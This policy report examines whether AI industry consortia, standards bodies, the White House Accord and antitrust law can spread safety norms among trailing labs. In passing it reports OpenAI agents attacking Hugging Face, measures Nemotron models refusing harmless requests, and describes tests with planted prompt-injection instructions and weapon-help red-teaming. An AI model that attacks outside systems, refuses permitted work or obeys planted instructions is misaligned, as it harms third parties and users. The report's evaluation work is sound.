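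These tools can protect a company from attackers and from its own agents, but they have little to do with whether a developer should release a powerful model. Nvidia's announcement calls for "rigorous evaluation" in general terms, but sets no test that partners must pass before a release and no penalty for carelessness.

The alliance is more specific about what it wants from governments. It asks them to treat open models as defensive assets, warns against blanket restrictions on the most capable ones, and calls for public and private investment in shared datasets, test methods and attack simulators. The clearest norm it spreads is therefore that publishing strong models is responsible.

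There is a real argument for that view, since Hugging Face had to rely on an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the OpenAI agents that attacked it. But many of the partners sell open models or build on them, so they have a commercial reason to believe it. Nobody in the alliance has a strong interest in arguing the opposite, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic, as HotHardware noted, did not join.

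### Tests for open-weight models

A second effort is closer to a common standard. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on the risks businesses take when they use open-weight models. Model Risk Bench groups these risks into categories and supplies tests for each (Scale AI, *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready*, 2026). Scale AI, which sells training data and model customisation, built tests for risks that lacked a public test.

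Nvidia and Microsoft developed a related list of risks with Artificial Analysis and more than twenty supporting partners, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The list covers cybersecurity, data protection, harmful content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The partners include Naver, Nous Research, Prime Intellect, Reflection AI and CrowdStrike, all members of the Nemotron Coalition. This is the best evidence so far that companies in a catch-up consortium also work on common safety measures. Mistral, which is developing the coalition's base model with Nvidia, is not among the named partners.

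Artificial Analysis launched its own Safety Index alongside the list. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers similar but harmless ones. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model can't do well by refusing everything. The company tests open-weight models without added filters, because an attacker with a private copy wouldn't use them.

The first version of the common standard covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, and leaves bias, manipulation and privacy for later. That is a sensible place to start, since members with different politics and customers can agree on it. But a consortium may also stop there and keep postponing the disputed topics to the next version.

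### What extra training did for Nemotron

Scale AI used tests from this effort to make Nvidia's existing Nemotron 3.5 models safer and published the results on December 1, 2026. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives most of the figures in the table. Lightning and Bolt are Nemotron models, and "thinking" means that the model reasons before it answers.

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
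|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score on dangerous requests, thinking on (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score on dangerous requests, thinking off | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Harmless requests refused, thinking on | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests to profile people that the model declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Planted instructions to waste tokens that the model ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% |

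The risk score comes from FORTRESS, a set of 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety, each with a harmless look-alike. Scale AI first trained Lightning on examples of good answers to dangerous, borderline and harmless requests. This lowered the score to 20.8 without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Later stages lowered it further but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

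The profiling test included requests for Bolt to sort job candidates by guessed traits such as religion. Bolt learned to decline most profiling requests while still completing 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. It also declined 54% of profiling requests in two areas its training did not cover, including tenant screening, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

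The training was cheap. For profiling, it took 27 hours of chip time and about $186 of computing. If one member can make a shared model safer for so little, cost is not a good reason for a consortium to skip this kind of work. Resistance to planted instructions also cut the cost of running the model in that test by more than 70%.

Scale AI sells the training, wrote the FORTRESS test and supplied the training data, so its methods may suit its own test particularly well. With thinking off, Lightning's risk score was still 38.1 after training, worse than its score with thinking on before training. Other users benefit only if Nvidia builds the same training into the models it publishes. Even then, undoing the training on a downloaded copy would probably be just as cheap.

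### Business risks and catastrophic risks

Most of Scale AI's results concern harms to the companies that use a model, or to their applicants and customers. Catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic or acting on its own against its operators, are different in kind. Businesses will demand protection against wasted tokens or unlawful hiring decisions, and can sue a supplier that fails to provide it. They have less reason to pay for protection against an epidemic, since most of the victims would be other people.

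The two overlap on whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, which both FORTRESS and the Safety Index cover. But refusals show only how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. Before publishing weights, a developer also needs to know what the model could do for someone who had removed those safeguards. The shared list of risks is not meant to be complete, and its examples do not include a model escaping its operator's control. Tests of how models act as agents are a better guide to that danger. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that open-weight models did worst on one new set of these tests.

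Nvidia's own rules matter most for the Nemotron Coalition, because Nvidia releases the joint model. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's framework, which places every AI product in one of five categories. A general-purpose model with a wide variety of undefined abilities belongs in the highest category, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. This is a real check, and few of the smaller coalition members could easily set up an equivalent.

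For each hazard, engineers then calculate a score:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability.

Each factor can be as high as 4, so the maximum score is 64. Severity depends on how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, rather than on how many people it affects. A permanent, sudden harm to one customer gets the same severity score as one to a million people. This is a poor way to single out catastrophes, though it may be adequate for comparing faults in ordinary products.

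In the framework's worked example, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a score of 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast people can use the model and adding a hidden watermark to its output reduce the score to 5. That reduction is plausible when the model runs on Nvidia's own servers, but someone with a downloaded copy can switch off the prompt filter and the speed limit. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risks once a model is available for download.

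The framework also defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models, so a catch-up consortium doesn't build one until it overtakes everyone else. Simkin and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia was not developing frontier models and that the company would update the framework regularly. If the definition still holds for Nemotron 4, Nvidia could skip the extra stress tests it reserves for frontier models, even if the model is as capable as those the leaders kept behind strong safeguards a year earlier.

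### How careful are the members on their own?

A consortium can spread good safety practices only if some of its members already follow them. The best public comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Independent experts grade nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

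The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Mistral last. The scores in the table come from MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The table also shows which companies had signed three other commitments. The EU code of practice is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose models can use it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Its column shows who had signed when the European Commission published its first list in August 2025. The White House Accord is a safety pledge from September 2026.

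| Company | Rank | Score | EU code | White House Accord | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.01 | Yes | Yes (Google) | No |
| Meta | 4 | – | Refused | Yes | No |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 5–6 | – | No | No | No |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 7 | 0.65 | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
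| DeepSeek | 8 | 0.47 | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 9 | 0.33 | Yes | No | Yes |

Signing a safety code is a poor guide to a company's practices. Mistral signed the whole EU code but came last in the experts' grading, while Meta refused to sign and rose from sixth to fourth. SpaceXAI and Mistral, the only graded members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, both failed. The alliance didn't cause their grades, since it began after the experts had finished grading, but on this evidence neither company brought good safety practices for other members to copy.

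The Index's scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves, as eWEEK notes. A company that publishes little about its work can score badly even if its engineers are careful. Mistral is the only coalition member among the nine companies scored, which leaves out Nvidia, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, among others. Some of them may be much better than Mistral, but outsiders can't easily find out.

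The leading firms do not provide a fixed standard for others to reach either. Anthropic ranked first but received only a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Looser commitments were the norm that spread most clearly among these four firms, and they spread without a consortium.

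### The leaders plan a standards body

The leading AI firms are building a separate institution. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on July 14, 2026. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three firms tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027.

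It would support outside testing before models are released, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the labs' existing voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members think has too few resources.

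Trailing firms would have little part in the Authority at first. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report by The Information that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. The standards would apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A successful catch-up consortium could then be subject to rules its competitors wrote, and some people in the industry already fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry. A capability threshold would also give a consortium a reason to release models just below it.

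The three labs first wanted a body that involved the government, but that plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to the same report. Huang's opposition is relevant to what standards open-model consortia are likely to accept, because Nvidia is their main sponsor. He may sincerely doubt that new rules would help, but stricter rules for powerful open models would also hurt Nvidia's business.

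The labs' planned Standards Authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has specified the Authority's enforcement powers. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry. Most brokerage firms are legally required to join it, and a government agency supervises it. A similar body without government backing would lack what makes brokers obey FINRA.

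### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

One agreement does include both leaders and laggards. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who prefers that term to artificial intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and tries to stop its models from breaking into other systems.
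- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings would give the trailing signatories more direct contact with the leaders' safety work than any other current agreement provides for.

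The Accord's effect is less certain. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies already followed several of these practices, and that OpenAI's controls had failed to keep its agents away from Hugging Face. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

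The government has since added some pressure. At its first meeting, in October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A deadline makes it easier to see who has kept the promise, though a company can hire an auditor on time and still give that auditor little access.

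Nvidia is the only company in the Nemotron Coalition that signed the Accord. If it treats Nemotron 4 as a frontier model and has the controls audited, its partners will get some of the benefit. Mistral and Reflection AI have promised nothing under the Accord for the models they train themselves.

### Why safer labs may race faster

Even a standard that everyone follows may reduce danger less than it seems to. Gan applied his model of three racing labs to the Accord. The Accord's audits might lead labs to do more safety work, but the Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

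In the model's starting case, each lab spends half its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Suppose a rule raises every lab's safety share to 25%. Each lab still gains as much from arriving early. But the added safety work makes development less dangerous, so a month's delay prevents less harm, and the labs speed up.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research | Risk when labs race | Risk if a common rule also limits speed |
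|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety work therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. The result is similar if audits make safety research more productive instead. With research a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

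The model probably exaggerates how much real labs would speed up. In the model, a lab can spend 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on capability research, leaving none for customers, because serving them brings it no benefit. Real companies need the revenue. A fall of 21 percentage points would also be a large improvement if the real risk were anywhere near 75%.

The same reasoning applies to a consortium. Common safeguards make a joint model less dangerous to develop quickly, so members may feel free to do so. A consortium can therefore adopt safety norms without slowing the race.

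### Would rival standards bodies compete on rigour or leniency?

If the leaders have their Authority and open-model developers keep their own guidance, companies may be able to choose whose approval to seek. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modeled how the sponsor of a product chooses a certifier. A lenient certifier's approval is easier to get but persuades fewer buyers. The sponsor therefore picks the most lenient certifier that buyers still believe, and a sponsor with a weaker product needs a stricter one.

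An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work in AI. A model's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buyers can't see it. A certifier approves models that score at least t, so buyers expect an approved model to score (t + 100)/2. Suppose they buy only if they expect a score of at least 70. A company with no reputation then needs a certifier with a threshold of 40. If buyers trust the company enough to add 10 points to their estimate, a threshold of 20 is enough. If they distrust it and subtract 10, it needs a threshold of 60.

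Second-tier firms with poor safety records have the most to prove, but that does not always give them a reason to want a strict standard. If buyers are content with 50, a company with no reputation needs a threshold of zero, which means a certifier that approves everything.

Competing standards bodies are therefore likely to set strict tests for harms that fall on customers and lenient ones for harms that fall on other people. A bank will insist on good tests for data leaks and unlawful profiling, and Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial reason to supply them. It gains little from a strict test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Pressure for strict tests of catastrophic risks has to come from someone other than the customer, such as a government or an insurer.

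The leaders' standards may not be ideal either. A body run by closed-model companies might require safeguards that only a company with control of its servers can provide. Such a requirement could be right for a very dangerous model, but it would also keep out open competitors whose models pose little danger. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the body adopted it for safety or to exclude competitors.

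One proposal might avoid having two standards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets out a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so it is hard to call the standard impossible to meet. FAR.AI tested four models by trying to get their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood these attempts, but those from xAI and Google, which was then behind the leaders, did not. However, a consortium that publishes its models' weights can copy only the defences that are part of the model itself.

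Congress may also decide how much choice companies get over who verifies their models. Hashim and colleagues report that two of the three main bills on frontier AI rely on independent organisations to do this. If developers can choose their verifier, the government will also have to set a minimum standard for verifiers.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, and their results have varied widely. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. A few years later, the main American chemical industry association introduced Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. At first, companies assessed their own progress.

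Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used US government records of toxic releases, weighted by toxicity, to compare members with other companies across about 3,600 chemical plants. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join. King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little, and the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

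Later research suggests that the type of harm matters too. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If AI companies behave similarly, shared norms will help most with failures that embarrass or bankrupt the developer, and least with risks that fall mainly on other people.

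After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of experts, some on loan from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account.

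The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without success. In 1987 the government found operators asleep on duty there and ordered a shutdown. In early 1988 INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO's power depends partly on the government regulator, which can close a plant that ignores its peers.

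| Scheme | Who checks the members | What happens to a member that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly the members themselves | Little, since nobody was expelled |
| INPO | Teams of outside experts | Pressure from other chief executives, costlier insurance, and a regulator that can close the plant |
| White House Accord | An auditor that each company hires | No penalty in the agreement |
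| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Outside testers and qualified auditors, under current plans | Undecided |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Nobody | Nothing |

The AI schemes look more like Responsible Care than INPO. The Accord is the closest to INPO, because it requires outside auditors and has some government pressure behind it. But the companies don't have to publish their audit results or show them to each other, so a company that does badly may not be embarrassed.

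INPO also had two advantages that a catch-up consortium lacks. Its members mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so a company lost little by teaching another how to run a plant safely. They also knew that one more serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. After an accident with a rival's model, an AI company might face stricter rules, but it might also gain the rival's business.

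A consortium could still sanction members itself, because it controls things they want. Nvidia could refuse compute or early access to a partner that released an unsafe model. That threat weakens once the joint model is open, since a company that has left the group can still download it.

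## What does competition law let lagging firms share?

Consortium members are usually competitors, so competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) limits what they may agree on, including how long to hold back a dangerous model. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to stop cartels, in which rivals agree to charge more or sell less. A safety agreement can look similar, because companies that promise to delay a model are also promising to sell less for a while.

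### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A court first asks whether there is an agreement. Section 1 applies if Mistral and Reflection AI promise each other to delay their models, even if they write nothing down, but not if Mistral decides alone to delay a model by two months.

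The court then asks whether the agreement is one of the few kinds that are illegal outright ("per se"). These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that such an agreement harmed competition, and the court won't consider whether the companies had good reasons or were too small to affect the market.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually in a market where the companies have a large share. The companies can reply that the agreement also helps competition, for example by leading to a better or cheaper product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. In 2009 Michael Carrier, a law professor, found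 that plaintiffs had failed to show harm to competition in 97% of the rule-of-reason cases decided over the previous ten years. A consortium's legal risk therefore depends mostly on whether a court treats its agreement as one of the banned kinds.

If a legitimate joint venture needs a restraint that would be illegal on its own, courts can judge the restraint under the rule of reason. Lawyers call such a restraint ancillary. Suppose two labs train a model together and agree that neither will sell it before a joint launch. Without this term, one partner could sell the finished model first, so both might decline to invest. A promise to delay the models they build separately does nothing for the joint project, so a court would judge it as a separate agreement. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) discusses the doctrine for AI firms, whose rising costs are pushing them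 into research consortia and compute pools.

### What the cooperative research act adds

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduces the antitrust risk of joint research in two ways, though it doesn't exempt that research from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. And if the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. The notice must name the members and describe the project's aims, and the government publishes a summary.

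Normally a successful plaintiff recovers three times the damage and can collect all of it from any one of the companies. Suppose a four-member venture costs its customers $50 million. Without notification, the smallest member might have to pay $150 million by itself. Notification would limit the damages it could owe to $50 million, a protection worth more to a start-up than to Meta.

Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. For production, the limit on damages applies only if the main facilities are in the United States and any foreign member's home country treats American companies as well as its own. In 2004 Congress extended the act to organisations that develop standards, though not to the companies that take part in them. The leaders' planned Standards Authority might therefore be liable only for single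 damages, while its founders would still risk triple damages.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the act defines joint ventures broadly enough to cover many AI safety projects. The definition includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, but excludes agreements that restrict output.

The act also excludes any term that stops members from doing other research, unless the term is reasonably necessary to protect the venture's results or the secrets members bring to it. Pooling is most likely to reduce racing if members give up their own competing models, but the act might not protect a requirement that they do so. A court might still accept the requirement as necessary for the venture, but if it didn't, the members could owe triple damages.

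### No American guidelines since 2024

For more than twenty years, companies could also rely on guidelines that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent groups had the skills, equipment and motive to do similar research. Neither applied to agreements that were illegal outright.

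A catch-up consortium would have fitted the research zone well, because three stronger groups, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are outside it. If those three had pooled their research, they would have had to argue that firms such as Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI were comparable competitors.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the law firm Cadwalader, they said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* adds that the agencies advised companies to consult the statutes and case law instead, though many companies lack the expertise to do so.

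On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked the public what new guidance should cover, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, also a free-market research centre, proposed that the rule of reason normally apply to joint research, shared infrastructure and safety testing, with safe harbours where appropriate.

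The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and appear to have published no replacement by late 2026. The statutes and past court decisions still apply, so joint research is as legal as before, but companies have less reassurance. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that employees of leading AI developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more.

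A consortium can still ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a specific plan. Felstead considers this more onerous than relying on general guidelines. A favourable answer doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

### The European research exemption

The EU's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also bans agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exception if an agreement improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet these conditions. Since July 2023, a regulation on research and development has automatically exempted whole classes of agreements, and it remains in force until June 2035.

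If the members compete with each other, the exemption applies only if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% when they sign. It lasts as long as the joint research does. If they also produce or sell the result jointly, it lasts until seven years after the first sale and can continue beyond that while their combined share remains at or below 25%.

Suppose four labs have a combined share of 22% when they sign. They start selling their joint model in January 2027, and it soon raises their share above 25%. They still remain exempt until January 2034. If their share is above 25% then, they have to justify their agreement under the general rule, but it is not automatically illegal. The regulation therefore favours firms that are small when they sign, and keeps protecting them for years if they catch up.

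All members must also have full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. This protects small members from a sponsor that wants to keep the joint model for itself. But it also lets each member copy the model, adapt it and compete with its partners, which makes it harder for a consortium to reduce the number of racers for long.

An agreement loses the exemption entirely if it contains certain terms. Members may not fix the prices they charge customers or limit how much they produce or sell, though they may set targets for joint production and joint sales. They may not stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint project ends. They may agree not to run competing research while the project lasts, which gives a European consortium a legally safer way to replace several training runs with one during that time.

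### China and Japan

China's Anti-Monopoly Law explicitly bans agreements between competitors to restrict the development of new technology or products, including agreements to slow AI research. The law exempts agreements to improve technology, develop new products or unify standards if the companies can show that consumers benefit and that the agreement does not severely harm competition. A group like the Chinese model and chip alliance that StepFun helped to form would find it much easier to justify its agreement than Chinese labs that agreed to pause.

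Japan's Fair Trade Commission has had guidelines on joint research since 1993. Joint research by competitors usually raises no problem if their combined market share is 20% or less. Above that, the commission considers the details, including whether the firms could have done the research alone. As in the EU, members can generally agree not to pursue the same research separately during the project, but a restriction that continues afterwards is suspect.

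### Four labs and five things to share

This section uses a hypothetical example of four second-tier labs that sell access to their models in the United States and Europe and together have 22% of the market. They want to share compute, a base model, evaluation results and the release dates of their own models, and to promise to delay releases for safety. The promise could cover only the joint model or everything they sell, and the law treats the two very differently. The ratings in the table are estimates because they apply existing rules to a new kind of case.

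| What the labs share | Risk in the US | Risk in the EU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Low | Low | Members can build something they could not build alone |
| Base model | Low | Low | Strong outside rivals remain, and every member can use the model |
| Results of safety tests | Low | Low | They need not reveal prices or commercial plans |
| Release dates of their own models | High | High | Each lab learns when it can safely delay or raise prices |
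| Promise to hold the joint model until it passes tests | Low | Low | It concerns only the product they make together |
| Promise to delay all their models | High | High | It limits output outside the joint project |

Compute and the base model are ordinary subjects for joint research. The labs would notify the American agencies to limit the damages they could owe, and in the EU their 22% share at signing would be below the 25% limit. If they also gave up their own models, the number of competing research groups, including the three leaders', would fall from seven to four. A court would look more closely at that version of the project, which is also the one most likely to reduce racing among the members.

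Sharing evaluation results is low-risk if members exchange only what they need for safety. A rival learns nothing about prices from a finding that a certain trick makes models ignore their safeguards. But with a complete set of scores for an unreleased model, a rival could work out how strong the model is and perhaps how soon it will be released. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they mostly used models that were already public, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared antitrust scrutiny.

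OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, points out that airlines may already exchange sensitive information for safety (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). In 2015, Congress created an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. The exemption might cover some test results, such as a newly discovered way to attack models, but probably not a general comparison of what models can do.

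Release dates are much more sensitive. A lab that knows its rivals will release nothing before June can postpone its own improvements until May. In the EU, exchanging such plans can be illegal even if nobody proves that it affected customers. American courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but the exchange can also serve as evidence of an agreement to limit output. Even Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that wants more freedom for start-ups to collaborate, argues in its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that sharing future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". Consortium members need to know when the joint model is due, so they could share that date and keep their own plans private.

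A promise to test the joint model before releasing it is the easiest kind of delay to defend under competition law, because testing is part of developing a product and partners have a legitimate interest in protecting their shared reputation. The legal risk increases if the group keeps a permanent veto over what members do with their copies, since EU law requires full access to the final results.

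A promise to delay all their models carries the most legal risk. A US court could condemn it outright, without considering that the four labs have only 22% of the market or that customers could still buy from Anthropic. In the EU it would probably count as a limit on output, and the whole agreement would lose its automatic exemption, including the parts about compute and the base model. The labs could reduce the risk to the rest of the agreement by putting the promise in a separate contract, but the promise itself would still be open to challenge.

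### Is it easier to speed up together than to slow down?

On this evidence, competition law is easier on laggards who pool resources to go faster than on leaders who agree to slow down. This is mainly because joint research usually gives customers more or better products, while a slowdown gives them less, at least in the short term. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Competitor Collaboration in the AI Era* defends the distinction, arguing that the law should target agreements that suppress rivalry rather than those that make it more effective. It counts joint safety work among the helpful agreements. But if rivalry itself creates the danger, as in most models of AI races, a rule that favours more effective rivalry can increase that danger.

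Laggards also get a smaller advantage from their low market share. Four labs that together hold 22% of the market can use the EU exemption, while the three leaders would probably be too large to use it for a joint model. Low market share does not help when the law bans a type of agreement outright. An agreement among a few second-tier labs to slow down would do customers little harm, but it could be just as illegal as one among the leaders.

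The Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to a safety defence. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason concerns only how an agreement affects competition. A lab arguing that racing to build AI is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

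*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses its work, and other labs pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the labs have little reason to trust each other to stop. If each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can order a pause, the plan is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. A formal pact between the labs carries the most risk. The commitments, monitoring and penalties that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

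### The lawsuit over the leaders' call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs, who seek to represent other subscribers nationwide, argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

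Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves. They accept that a company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Because SpaceXAI is a second-tier firm, the case also shows that a trailing lab can be sued for joining the leaders' safety effort.

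Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. His essay asked the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption, and Lehane then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint presents Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to proceed without a waiver as evidence of intent. Companies that read the complaint may conclude that asking publicly for legal permission is itself risky.

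The case has weaknesses. Several executives can support the same idea without promising each other anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone is not enough to start an antitrust case. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence of cooperation, but companies can work on safety together without agreeing to slow down. Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, and a slowdown in what they received is hard to see because OpenAI and Google both released stronger models in November. Still, even a weak case can be expensive to fight, and the plaintiffs want triple damages.

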